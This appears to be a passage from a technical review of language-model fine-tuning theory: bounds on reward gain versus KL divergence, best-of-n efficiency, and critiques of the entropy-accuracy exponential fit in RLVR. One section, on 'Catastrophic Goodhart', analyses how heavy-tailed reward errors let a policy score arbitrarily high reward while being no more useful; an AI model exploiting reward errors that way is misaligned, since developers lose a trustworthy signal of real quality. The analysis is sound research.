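If rewards always lie between 0 and some maximum, the tail condition holds automatically. For this case, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gain by the maximum reward times √(KL/2). When a program marks answers right or wrong, the maximum is 1, so raising accuracy by 30 percentage points requires a KL of at least 0.18 nats. In the earlier four-answer example, training raised the probability of the most common answer from 0.40 to 0.73. The reward gain was 0.327, very close to the bound of 0.331 at that KL.

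For any reward that meets the tail condition, the bound limits the gain to σ√2 times √KL. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite initial slope against √KL, so it must predict impossible gains for these rewards when √KL is very small.

### When the bound fails

If very high scores are common enough, limiting the KL divergence does not limit the average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which named this failure, shows that when the errors in a reward have heavy tails, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

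Suppose a policy behaves like the starting model except that, with a small probability q, it draws from the top-scoring fraction p of responses. Its KL from the starting model is at most q·log(1/p). Suppose one response in a million scores above 1,000 and one in a trillion scores above 1,000,000. With a KL limit of 0.01 nats, the policy can draw from the top millionth about 0.07% of the time, which adds at least 0.7 to the average reward. If it instead draws from the top trillionth about 0.04% of the time, it adds at least 360. Still rarer responses would add even more at the same KL.

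Best-of-n is much less exposed, because it never makes a response more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n's gain grows only as a power of log n for a family of heavy tails somewhat milder than those in this example.

Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of several and found them consistent with light-tailed error, and Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. To study the failure, Zhang and colleagues had to create it by raising reward scores to powers as high as the tenth. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward, which came from a stronger reward model, then rose and collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The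 square-root bound is a reasonable assumption for today's reward models, but a developer should check the tails of any new reward before relying on the bound.

### How far best-of-n moves

In the 2022 curves, best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula follows from ranking the starting model's responses by reward. If u is the fraction that score below a given response, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random response and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n. The KL is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected responses, and the average of log u among them is −1/n, which gives the formula.

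This calculation treats every value of u as a separate response, but each response has nonzero probability and so occupies a strip of values, from a to b. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-n selects that response with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, and that the true KL can't exceed the formula. The formula counts differences in density within a strip, even though the whole strip is one response. Merging outcomes can lower a KL but never raise it, and Mroueh's proof of the same result uses this principle.

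The gap between the formula and the actual KL can be very large. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. Best-of-n can at most give the better answer every time, so its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. At 60,000 samples, the formula gives 10 nats.

The formula is accurate for long, varied responses. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or under 0.0005 nats for 16 samples and a δ of one in a million. The formula fails when the model has few plausible answers. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was already clearly too high at about 20 samples for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" It is therefore least reliable for models that have already lost much of their diversity.

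Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses ε, the starting model's probability for the selected response. It agrees with the old formula when nε is small and approaches log(1/ε) when nε is large. The old formula is an upper bound on KL, so any error it introduces in published curves makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

When rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 achieves 92% of the square-root bound. The formula gives a distance of 1.84 nats for 16 samples, and the bound at that distance is 1.92σ. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77σ above the mean.

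| Samples (n) | KL from the formula (nats) | Bound on the gain | Expected gain | Share of the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ | 91% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 94% |

### The exact limit

An upper bound doesn't tell us what the best policy actually achieves. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work this out exactly. The four researchers, all at Apple, start from the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ, which the four-answer example called β:

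π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = λ log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + λ log Z.

Averaged over the tuned policy's responses, the first term on the right is λ·KL(π*‖π₀). Averaged over the starting model's responses, it is −λ·KL(π₀‖π*). Subtracting one average from the other removes λ log Z and leaves

gain = λ[KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)].

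The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL in both directions. No policy with the same KL(π*‖π₀) can have a higher average reward, because it would then score higher than π* on the penalized objective, which π* maximizes. Varying λ therefore gives the largest possible gain at each distance. In the four-answer example, λ is 0.72 and the two divergences are 0.220 and 0.234, which gives the gain of 0.327.

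Reward can grow with √KL, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far in saying that their theorem "disproves" this idea. Suppose rewards under the starting model are normal with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the model's probabilities by exp(r/λ) and renormalizing shifts the whole reward distribution up by σ²/λ and leaves its width unchanged, so the gain is σ²/λ. The KL is σ²/(2λ²) in each direction, so λ times the Jeffreys divergence and σ√(2·KL) both equal this gain.

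The square-root formula is an exact special case of the new one, and for normal rewards the upper bound is achievable. The formula is also approximately right for other light-tailed rewards when the policy has moved only a little. But the theorem rules out a square-root law that holds for every reward at every distance.

The table shows how much the shape of the reward distribution matters by comparing three shapes at a KL of 1.84 nats, the value the formula gives for best-of-16. In each case, σ is the standard deviation.

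| Rewards under the starting model | Largest possible gain | Best-of-16 gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bunched below a ceiling, with an exponential tail of worse responses | 0.94σ | 0.94σ |
| Normal | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| Bunched above a floor, with an exponential tail of better responses | 3.29σ | 2.38σ |

The square-root formula gives 1.92σ in all three cases, which is twice the true limit in the top row and far below it in the bottom row. The bound doesn't apply to the bottom row, because an exponential upper tail is heavier than a normal one and so violates the tail condition.

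Best-of-n reaches the limit exactly in the top row but gets 72% of it in the bottom row. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that the top row's distribution is the only one for which best-of-n produces the optimal policy. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by n·u^(n−1), while the optimal policy multiplies it by an exponential of the reward. The two factors match only if the logarithm of u increases linearly with reward.

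They also prove that if the reward is a sum of local scores along the response and n grows exponentially with response length, the KL per token between the two policies shrinks to zero as responses get longer, though the total KL can still be substantial.

### Estimating the limit before training

The exact formula seems to require the optimal policy, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues solve this by rewriting the gain as a covariance over the starting model's responses. In practice, a developer draws n responses to a prompt from the starting model, scores them as r₁ to rₙ, and gives each one a weight

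wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ).

The estimates are then

- gain = Σ wᵢrᵢ − (1/n) Σ rᵢ
- KL = (1/λ) Σ wᵢrᵢ − log[(1/n) Σ exp(rᵢ/λ)].

Repeating this for many values of λ and averaging over prompts traces the whole limit curve, with no training and no fitted constants. The MIT researchers used the same kind of weights to imitate training in their work on preference data. About 1,000 responses per prompt were enough for most of the curve. Small values of λ need more, because a few high-scoring responses then get nearly all the weight.

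They tested this on two tasks. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For summarization, they used Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and Reddit posts. They estimated each limit from 10,000 responses per prompt and compared it with the gains from best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, and from the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO. The table gives each method's largest gain within the range of KL that the estimated limit covers, in the units of each task's reward model.

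| | Safety | Share of limit | Summarization | Share of limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

The best PPO run on summarization was too noisy for the main comparison, which instead uses a run that reached a gain of 0.187, or 48% of the limit. The largest gains can occur at different KLs, but both reinforcement learning methods stayed well below the limit at every KL tested. Their gains also depended on their settings. In the safety task, the largest gain ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 across PPO runs and from 1.89 to 2.12 across GRPO runs.

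Best-of-n's near-perfect score at the top of the range is less impressive because of how the limit is estimated. The estimated KL for a prompt can't exceed log n, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 responses, and the safety curve ends at 9.14. At that point almost all the weight for a typical prompt is on a single response, so the estimated limit is little more than the reward of the best response in the sample, and best-of-10,000 is bound to come close to that.

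The true limit may be higher than the estimate. For normally distributed rewards, a KL of 9.14 nats would allow a gain of 4.28σ, while the best of 10,000 responses averages only 3.85σ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that too few samples make the estimate too low at high KL. Best-of-n also stayed close to the limit at moderate KL, which is better evidence for it because the estimate is more reliable there.

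PPO and GRPO fall short of the largest possible reward gain, and if the true limit is higher than estimated, the gap is even wider. It is less clear how much of the gap a better algorithm could close, because the limit assumes each response's probability can vary freely, whereas training adjusts one network used for every prompt. Best-of-n avoids that constraint but has to generate and score n responses for every answer it gives.

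In these tests, the methods were scored with the same reward they optimized. The estimator can also handle a separate gold reward if a developer keeps the weights from the proxy reward but uses gold scores in the two averages that make up the gain. In principle, this could show before any training where the gold reward will peak. At high KL, however, the estimate depends on a few responses with the highest proxy scores, so people would need to judge those responses.

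### The same distance with different diversity

All of these results limit the reward at a given KL but don't determine diversity. Suppose a set of responses with a total starting probability of 1% earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. A policy that gives only the rewarded responses, in their original proportions, raises the average reward from 0.01 to 1. Beirami and colleagues show that restricting a policy to responses with total probability w produces a KL of log(1/w), whatever those responses are. In this example, the KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

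The final policy has an entropy of zero if the rewarded set contains a single response, and 9.2 nats if it contains 10,000 equally likely responses. Both policies have the same reward and the same KL, and both lie exactly on the limit, so the final entropy cannot be calculated from reward and KL alone. One starting model could contain both sets, in which case whether all diversity disappears would depend only on the choice of reward.

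For tasks with right and wrong answers, the same calculation gives the minimum KL needed to reach a given accuracy. Perfect accuracy requires 0.69 nats if the starting model answers a question correctly half the time, and 1.61 nats if it answers correctly one time in five. A policy with a KL of 5 nats on such a question has changed in ways that accuracy didn't require.

A developer could get more out of the same samples by adding diversity to the estimate. KL equals the cross-entropy to the starting model minus the policy's entropy, so the entropy of the optimal policy is

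H(π*) = −Σ wᵢ log π₀(yᵢ) − KL.

Estimating whole-response entropy needs no extra sampling, because the starting model already provides the log-probability of each response yᵢ. Plotting this entropy against the estimated gain for each λ would give a curve before any training is done. But the curve would describe the optimal policy under a KL penalty. PPO and GRPO fell well short of that policy's reward in both tasks, so their entropy could change quite differently.

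## The exponential fit of accuracy to entropy in reasoning models

In May 2025, Cui, Zhang and colleagues fitted accuracy directly to policy entropy, with no KL divergence in between. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* gives this formula for models trained with RLVR:

R = −a·e^H + b.

Here R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy on training prompts, and each training run has its own fitted a and b.

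Since e^H can't fall below 1, accuracy can't rise above b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero. Cui and colleagues call this the ceiling. Suppose a run starts at 0.5 nats with 30% accuracy and has a ceiling of 50%. Then a is 0.31 and b is 0.81, which is higher than any accuracy the model can reach. The formula gives 45% accuracy at 0.15 nats and 48% at 0.05. Accuracy rises at a rate of a·e^H per nat of entropy lost, so losing a hundredth of a nat adds 0.5 percentage points at the start of this run and 0.3 at the end.

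### The models and the constants

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or coding problems. They added no KL penalty and no reward for entropy. They discarded any prompt for which a model's sampled responses were all correct or all incorrect.

Entropy dropped steeply at first and then fell slowly towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average over 11 runs of 2,400 updates, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 updates. The formula fitted the runs in every model family and on both kinds of task, as well as models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

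For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, three algorithms (GRPO, RLOO and PRIME) gave the same curve, while changing the training data changed the constants a and b. Cui and colleagues conclude that a and b reflect the model and the data, not the algorithm. But the three algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage, which is the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the average for its prompt. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effects of other training choices, such as batch size.

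Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Cui and colleagues suggest using this trend to predict a large model's final accuracy from runs on smaller ones. That would save a lot of money if it worked, but they fitted the trend to all five model sizes and didn't report testing it on a size they had left out. Comparisons between families are harder to interpret because the Qwen models and the largest Mistral model were trained on one set of mathematics problems, and the other models on an easier, grade-school set.

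*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a survey of exploration in RLVR, soon restated the formula and described b − a as the theoretical maximum reward that training can achieve.

### The forecast

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted a and b on the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. For the final step alone, the errors were 0.5 and 1.9 points.

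These results are good, but the task was easier than it sounds because the formula predicts accuracy from entropy, not time. Predicting accuracy at step 150 therefore requires the entropy at step 150, which the paper gives no way to predict. At step 36, a developer can calculate only the ceiling, which is the accuracy at zero entropy. That is still useful because entropy usually ends up near zero in runs of this kind.

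The 36 steps were also about 15% of training. In the 11-model average, three-quarters of the gain came in the first 8%. If the Qwen2.5 runs followed the same pattern, the fit covered most of the range of entropy and accuracy, and only the flat end of the curve was left to forecast. Cui and colleagues also don't say whether they chose the exponential before seeing the later steps. Gao and colleagues' forecast is stronger evidence because they chose their best-of-n formula before seeing the data it was used to predict.

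### A straight line would fit almost as well

At low entropy, e^H is nearly a straight line. In the invented run above, where entropy falls from 0.5 nats to zero and accuracy rises by 20 points, the best straight line stays within 0.6 points of the exponential, a smaller gap than the average forecast error in either task.

The published averages can't distinguish a straight line from an exponential either. If accuracy were a linear function of entropy, the share of the accuracy gained would always equal the share of the entropy lost. The table compares this with an exponential as entropy falls from 0.5 nats to zero.

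| | After 200 updates | After 800 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy lost, reported | 73% | 94% |
| Accuracy gained, reported | 76% | 93% |
| Accuracy gained, straight line | 73% | 94% |
| Accuracy gained, exponential | 78% | 95% |

The straight line is off by 3 points and 1 point, and the exponential is off by 2 points both times. Averages over 11 models are a crude test, but Cui and colleagues don't report a comparison with any other formula.

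The choice between an exponential and a straight line matters more for the ceiling. Suppose a developer sees the invented run only until entropy reaches 0.15 nats. A straight line through the first and last of those points puts the ceiling at 51.4% instead of 50%. This 1.4-point difference is larger than the final-step error in mathematics but smaller than the one in coding, so the mathematics forecasts are at best slight evidence for the exponential.

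A close fit was likely whatever the formula, because entropy and accuracy both change quickly and then level off, a pattern that *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) also describes. If both approach their final values at the same exponential rate over time, a plot of one against the other is exactly a straight line, even if neither affects the other. The close fit therefore doesn't show that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy. Showing that would require a reason why the same update should change both.

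### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues supply half of that reason with a theorem about a single training step. A language model gives each option a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. If a step changes the logits by small amounts Δz, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where π is the probability of an option and Cov is the covariance over options drawn from the current policy. Entropy falls when the step mostly raises the logits of options that were already likely.

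The remaining step is to find what training does to the logits. Under an idealized method called natural policy gradient, each logit changes by ηA, where η is the step size and A is the option's advantage. Substituting this gives

ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log π, A).

Entropy falls when likely options tend to be better than average, and it rises when unlikely options tend to be better. Ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what developers use, replaces A with π·A.

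The theorem assumes that training can adjust every logit in every context separately, but a real model's logits all depend on the same parameters. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives bounds on the entropy change without this assumption.

Cui and colleagues checked the policy-gradient version on a 7-billion-parameter model. The covariance was large while entropy fell quickly, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive. It was also larger on easier prompts. They write in their abstract that the two quantities "matched exactly", but they plot two curves with similar trends.

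In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) ran a stricter test on two Qwen2.5 models. They measured how the logits changed between successive checkpoints and used the first formula to predict the change in entropy. The prediction had the right sign in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7%, and a line fitted to the predicted and observed changes had a slope of 0.993. This accuracy is impressive because the formula assumes small steps and each run had only four intervals. But because Yu and colleagues used measured logit changes, their result supports the link from logits to entropy and does not test the link from advantage to logits.

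Two later papers work out the same effect for individual tokens. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), raising one token's logit lowers the entropy H only if the token's probability is above e^(−H). At an entropy of 0.3 nats, that threshold is 0.74. For a full GRPO step, the comparison is with a weighted average over the vocabulary instead. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model samples its likely tokens most often, so training has many more chances to reinforce them, which makes entropy easier to lose than to regain.

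### The exchange rate

The other half of the reason is the change in reward. Cui and colleagues don't calculate it, but it follows from their theorem. Treat each complete response as one option, as they do in their own check. A natural-gradient step multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηA) and rescales, which for small η raises the average reward by η·Var(A), where Var is the variance. Dividing this by the change in entropy gives

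dR/dH = −Var(A) / Cov(log π, A).

This ratio is the exchange rate between reward and entropy for one prompt. For a batch, the numerator and denominator are each averages over the batch.

It becomes much simpler when answers are either right or wrong. If p is the share of correct responses, Var(A) is p(1 − p), and the covariance is p(1 − p) times a gap g:

g = average log π of correct responses − average log π of wrong responses.

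The factor p(1 − p) cancels and leaves

dR/dH = −1/g.

Accuracy rises by 1/g for each nat of entropy lost. GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, but for a single prompt this doesn't affect the ratio, because it scales the changes in accuracy and entropy equally.

In the opening example, the four answers had probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Rewarding the most common answer gives g = 0.61, so accuracy rises by 1.65 percentage points when entropy falls by 0.01 nats. Rewarding the least common answer gives g = −1.14, so the exchange rate is positive and entropy rises along with accuracy.

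To see what g depends on, write H₁ for the entropy among correct responses and H₀ for the entropy among wrong ones. Then

g = H₀ − H₁ + log[p/(1 − p)].

The values of a and b should change with the model and the data, because the model determines how varied its right and wrong responses are, and the difficulty of the training prompts determines p. Measuring accuracy on a test set adds another dependence, because a gain on the training prompts may not carry over to the test problems. This could explain the positive correlation that Jin and colleagues found on an instruction-following benchmark.

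The exchange rate changes sign when g passes through zero. This happens at 50% accuracy if right and wrong responses have equal entropy, and at 12% if the wrong ones have 2 nats more. For complete reasoning traces, the two entropies can differ by hundreds of nats. H₀ − H₁ then far outweighs the last term, so the sign depends on which group has more entropy.

In mathematics, wrong responses usually have higher token entropy than correct ones. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in all 12 models they compared, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of them when they restricted the comparison to questions with enough responses of both kinds. Entropy should therefore fall as training raises accuracy. But if a model habitually gives the same short wrong answer and reaches the right one only through long and varied derivations, training should at first raise accuracy and entropy together.

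### Does the mechanism lead to an exponential?

The exchange rate does not have to follow the exponential formula. When the most common of the four answers earns the reward, the exchange rate falls from 1.65 to 0.50 per nat over the course of training, a drop of 70%. For the same loss of entropy, an exponential with fixed constants would fall by only 34%. Later gains require a greater loss of entropy in both cases, but the exponential does not match the shape of the decline.

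There is a case in which the exponential is exactly right. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) considers a model that chooses among many strategies with different average rewards, the best of which earns b. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by an exponential of its reward. The paper's "tilt law" says that log(b − R) is then a straight-line function of entropy with slope 1/κ, or equivalently

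R = b − a·e^(H/κ).

The constant κ describes how crowded the strategies are near the best reward. The law follows if all strategies start out equally likely and the number within a distance x of the best reward is proportional to x^κ. When κ is 1, strategies are evenly spread in reward near the best one, and the law becomes Cui and colleagues' formula. In simulations with κ at 0.5, 1 and 2, the fitted slopes were within 2.6% of the predicted ones.

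This is the best available argument for an exponential, but it doesn't justify the 2025 fits. The entropy in the tilt law is the entropy of the choice among strategies. In an example from *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, that entropy falls from 2.77 to 2.14 nats while token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27. There is also no reason to expect κ to be 1 in general. Finally, the derivation treats the strategies as a continuum, so it is least reliable near the ceiling, where only a few strategies are left.

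The size of the entropy loss is also hard to explain. Like the KL-penalized optimum, the exact natural-gradient step preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses. Suppose all responses are 1,000 tokens long, and token entropy averages 0.2 nats in correct responses and 0.4 in wrong ones. Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% then lowers average token entropy only from 0.30 to 0.26 nats, and even perfect accuracy leaves 0.20, whereas the entropy of Cui and colleagues' models fell almost to zero.

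With numbers like these, most of the entropy is lost through narrowing among the correct responses, or among the wrong ones, rather than through giving fewer wrong answers. This narrowing isn't needed to raise the reward. In real training it probably happens because each update uses only a few sampled responses and reinforces the correct ones, but not equally good ones that weren't sampled. If so, the fitted constant a combines the entropy lost by becoming more accurate with the entropy lost to an imprecise training method, and a different method should be able to change a.

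### Where the curve shifts or disappears

Batch size seems to alter the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares two runs of the same training recipe, one with 768 responses per update and the other with 2,048. Their entropy was nearly identical at each step, yet the larger-batch run did much better on separate benchmarks at every stage. Its estimated ceiling on held-out problems was also higher, at 0.645 against 0.610. Repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for these estimates. If a and b depended only on the model and the data, two runs with the same entropy would have the same accuracy.

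Those ceilings come from curves of accuracy against computing power, but they show how much a predicted ceiling can depend on the formula used to fit the data. In one long run, accuracy levelled off near 0.65. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, while a power law fitted to the same data predicted 1.0.

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods and found that their order by final entropy didn't match their order by accuracy at either model size. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of a standard set of mathematics problems, against 71.8% for GRPO. The team trained each model only once, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but the entropy paths were very different.

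In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on rewards decided by coin flips. Random rewards have no covariance with probability on average, so the theorem predicts that entropy should not change. Instead, entropy fell when training used clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and rose when training didn't. Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to clipping and to second-order effects that the theorem leaves out. In the runs without clipping, accuracy often improved as entropy rose.

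Different models can also lose entropy at very different speeds. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO collapsed early on Qwen3 models but not on the older Qwen 2.5 32B. This is consistent with the formula, since fast and slow runs could follow the same curve of accuracy against entropy. But a developer can't use the curve alone to predict how soon a run will reach the flat part.

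The relationship may not appear outside mathematics and coding. *PaperGuide* (2026) trained models to answer questions about research papers by calling tools over several turns, and argues that the assumed link between entropy and performance doesn't apply there. Part of the uncertainty in these tasks comes from what the tools return, which the policy doesn't control.

Cui and colleagues don't claim their pattern is universal, and they point out that other groups had seen entropy behave differently with other starting models or when training on responses from a different policy. They also say the ceiling applies only to training without entropy control. Their two methods for slowing the fall in entropy, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, scored higher on average than plain GRPO.

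*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, recommends that developers who still want to use such a curve fit it within one family of runs and never across tasks. Entropy ranges differ between its families, from one where 0.5 nats counts as high to another where entropy exceeds 3.8.

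## Experiments that change entropy directly

Several groups have deliberately raised or lowered entropy and measured the effect on accuracy. Ordinary training runs can't show whether losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy, because entropy falls and accuracy rises in nearly all of them. If the loss of entropy is the cause, keeping entropy high should keep accuracy low. If training changes both without one causing the other, a developer could preserve entropy with little or no loss of accuracy.

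### Holding entropy at its starting level

The most direct test is a run in which Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus to keep entropy near its starting level. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy on 1,000 training prompts was 0.366 nats before training. The weight on the bonus increased at each step where entropy was below this target and decreased at each step where it was above.

The controlled run ended with an entropy of 0.309 nats and the uncontrolled one with 0.018. On AIME 2024, the controlled model got 34.0% of its attempts right and the uncontrolled one 31.4%. Their average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were 45.4% and 45.0%, up from 20.4% before training. The 0.4-point difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the model clearly didn't need to lose its entropy to get better at mathematics.

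Jin and colleagues' main comparison covers 19 variants of this model. The table compares some of them with the exponential formula from 2025. The formula's two constants are set so that its curve passes through the starting model and the end of the plain GRPO run.

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Average mathematics accuracy | Accuracy from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 45.0% (by construction) |
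| One update per batch instead of four | 0.118 | 44.1% | 38.7% |
| Entropy bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 25.0% |
| Looser upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Below-average responses only | 0.884 | 42.7% | below zero |
| Above-average responses only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 45.2% |

Changing the constants would not make the formula fit these results. If accuracy falls as entropy rises, any model with more than 0.366 nats of entropy must score below the starting model's 20.4%, but two such models in the table score over 42%. The models in the last two rows differ 60-fold in entropy but by only 0.4 points in accuracy.

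In each pair, the entropy comes from the last training step and the accuracy from the run's best checkpoint on AIME 2025, so the two weren't always measured at the same point in training. This difference is unlikely to account for gaps of 20 points or more.

Protecting entropy limited improvement in coding, which was not part of the training. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, plain GRPO raised accuracy from 3.6% to 12.4%, while the run with the 0.366 target reached only 6.3%. The model trained only on below-average responses stayed at 3.6%. Across the 19 variants in the main comparison, the rank correlation between final entropy and accuracy was −0.86 for coding and −0.06 for the mathematics average.

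Jin and colleagues' rank correlations between entropy and accuracy during training are also mixed. They were −0.89 for coding, +0.63 for instruction following, +0.42 on AIME 2024, and between −0.15 and +0.09 on the other four benchmarks.

Part of the coding result may come from the sampling temperature used in testing. Answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a high-entropy model picks unlikely tokens more often, and one bad token can break a program. Testing at a lower temperature would show how much of the coding loss is due to these sampling errors and how much to weaker learning. The high-entropy models had the same disadvantage in mathematics but mostly kept up with the others.

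### Clipping, reused batches and training data

Some of the settings that change entropy most seem unrelated to it. One is clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. In the usual setup, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% in an above-average response or fallen by 20% in a below-average one.

The upper limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it past 1, but a token with probability 0.01 hits the limit at 0.012. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens that appear in good responses, and letting them grow would raise entropy. The lower limit restricts how far rare tokens in bad responses can fall, so loosening it lowers entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted clipping events over the first ten steps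 of a run and found that most involved low-probability tokens.

When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, final entropy was 30 times higher. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount reduced entropy slightly, from 0.018 to 0.016 nats, and tightening it to 12% raised entropy to 0.047. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy moved in the same directions in smaller models, averaged over three runs, with both true and random rewards. The effect on entropy looks solid, but the effect on accuracy was small and didn't track entropy. All three of Jin and colleagues' changes lowered the mathematics average, by 1.0 to 2.8 points.

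Reusing each batch for more updates makes entropy change faster in the direction it is already moving. With standard clipping, going from one update per batch to four cut final entropy by 85%, from 0.118 to 0.018 nats, with a gain of 0.9 points. With the looser upper limit, entropy was already rising, and extra updates made it rise faster.

Narrower training data also lowers entropy. A run on about 17,000 problems ended at 0.118 nats, and two runs on just 616 problems ended at 0.024 and 0.029. Despite their similar entropy, the run on a set that Jin and colleagues had built from a few clusters of similar problems scored 45.1%, while the run on a random selection scored 41.2%. This doesn't contradict the 2025 formula, which allows each dataset its own constants, but it means a developer can't compare two datasets by their final entropy.

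### Lower entropy without better answers

In Chen and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, random rewards changed entropy without teaching the model anything. Accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark sometimes declined in runs with clipping, where entropy fell, and often improved in runs without clipping, where entropy rose. These results suggest that lower entropy is not enough to raise accuracy.

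The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Chen and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-Math-7B to harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated for 20 passes through the data without improving. Two stronger models improved on the same problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that concentrating probability helps only when a model is already more likely to answer correctly, and can otherwise lock in wrong answers.

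Oddly, rewards assigned by coin flip can raise accuracy. The paper argues that this happens because random rewards do less damage to stronger models. But in its own equations, the average damage exactly cancels the benefit that correct rewards would have brought, whatever the model's strength, so on average the model has nothing to learn from. The argument can explain why a strong model's accuracy is steadier, but not why it rises. These experiments are better evidence that entropy can fall without a gain than of where gains come from.

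The covariance theorem wrongly predicts that entropy stays constant in these runs because it includes only first-order effects. These cancel when pushes up and down are equally likely, but second-order effects don't.

Suppose a policy chooses between two options, and a random reward moves the log-odds between them by 0.5, up or down with equal chance. If the options start out equally likely, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.663 nats either way, because an even split has the highest possible entropy. If they start at 95% and 5%, entropy is initially 0.199 nats. A shift toward the likelier option lowers it to 0.138, and a shift toward the other raises it to 0.278, so the average rises to 0.208.

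Chen and colleagues work out where the sign changes. For small steps and an option with probability β, average entropy falls when

1 + (1 − 2β) log[β/(1 − β)] > 0,

which holds for β between 0.176 and 0.824. Outside that range the policy is already lopsided and random pushes raise its entropy. This fits the rise they saw without clipping. Clipping adds a downward pull that the theorem also leaves out, and it needed very few tokens to do so: in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, it never affected more than 0.2% of them.

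The theorem's estimate also does poorly with real rewards, at least for individual steps. Hao and colleagues compared it with measured entropy changes in three Qwen models and found correlations between 0 and 0.05. Their own formula, which accounts for clipping and for the entropy at each position in the response, reached a correlation of about 0.4.

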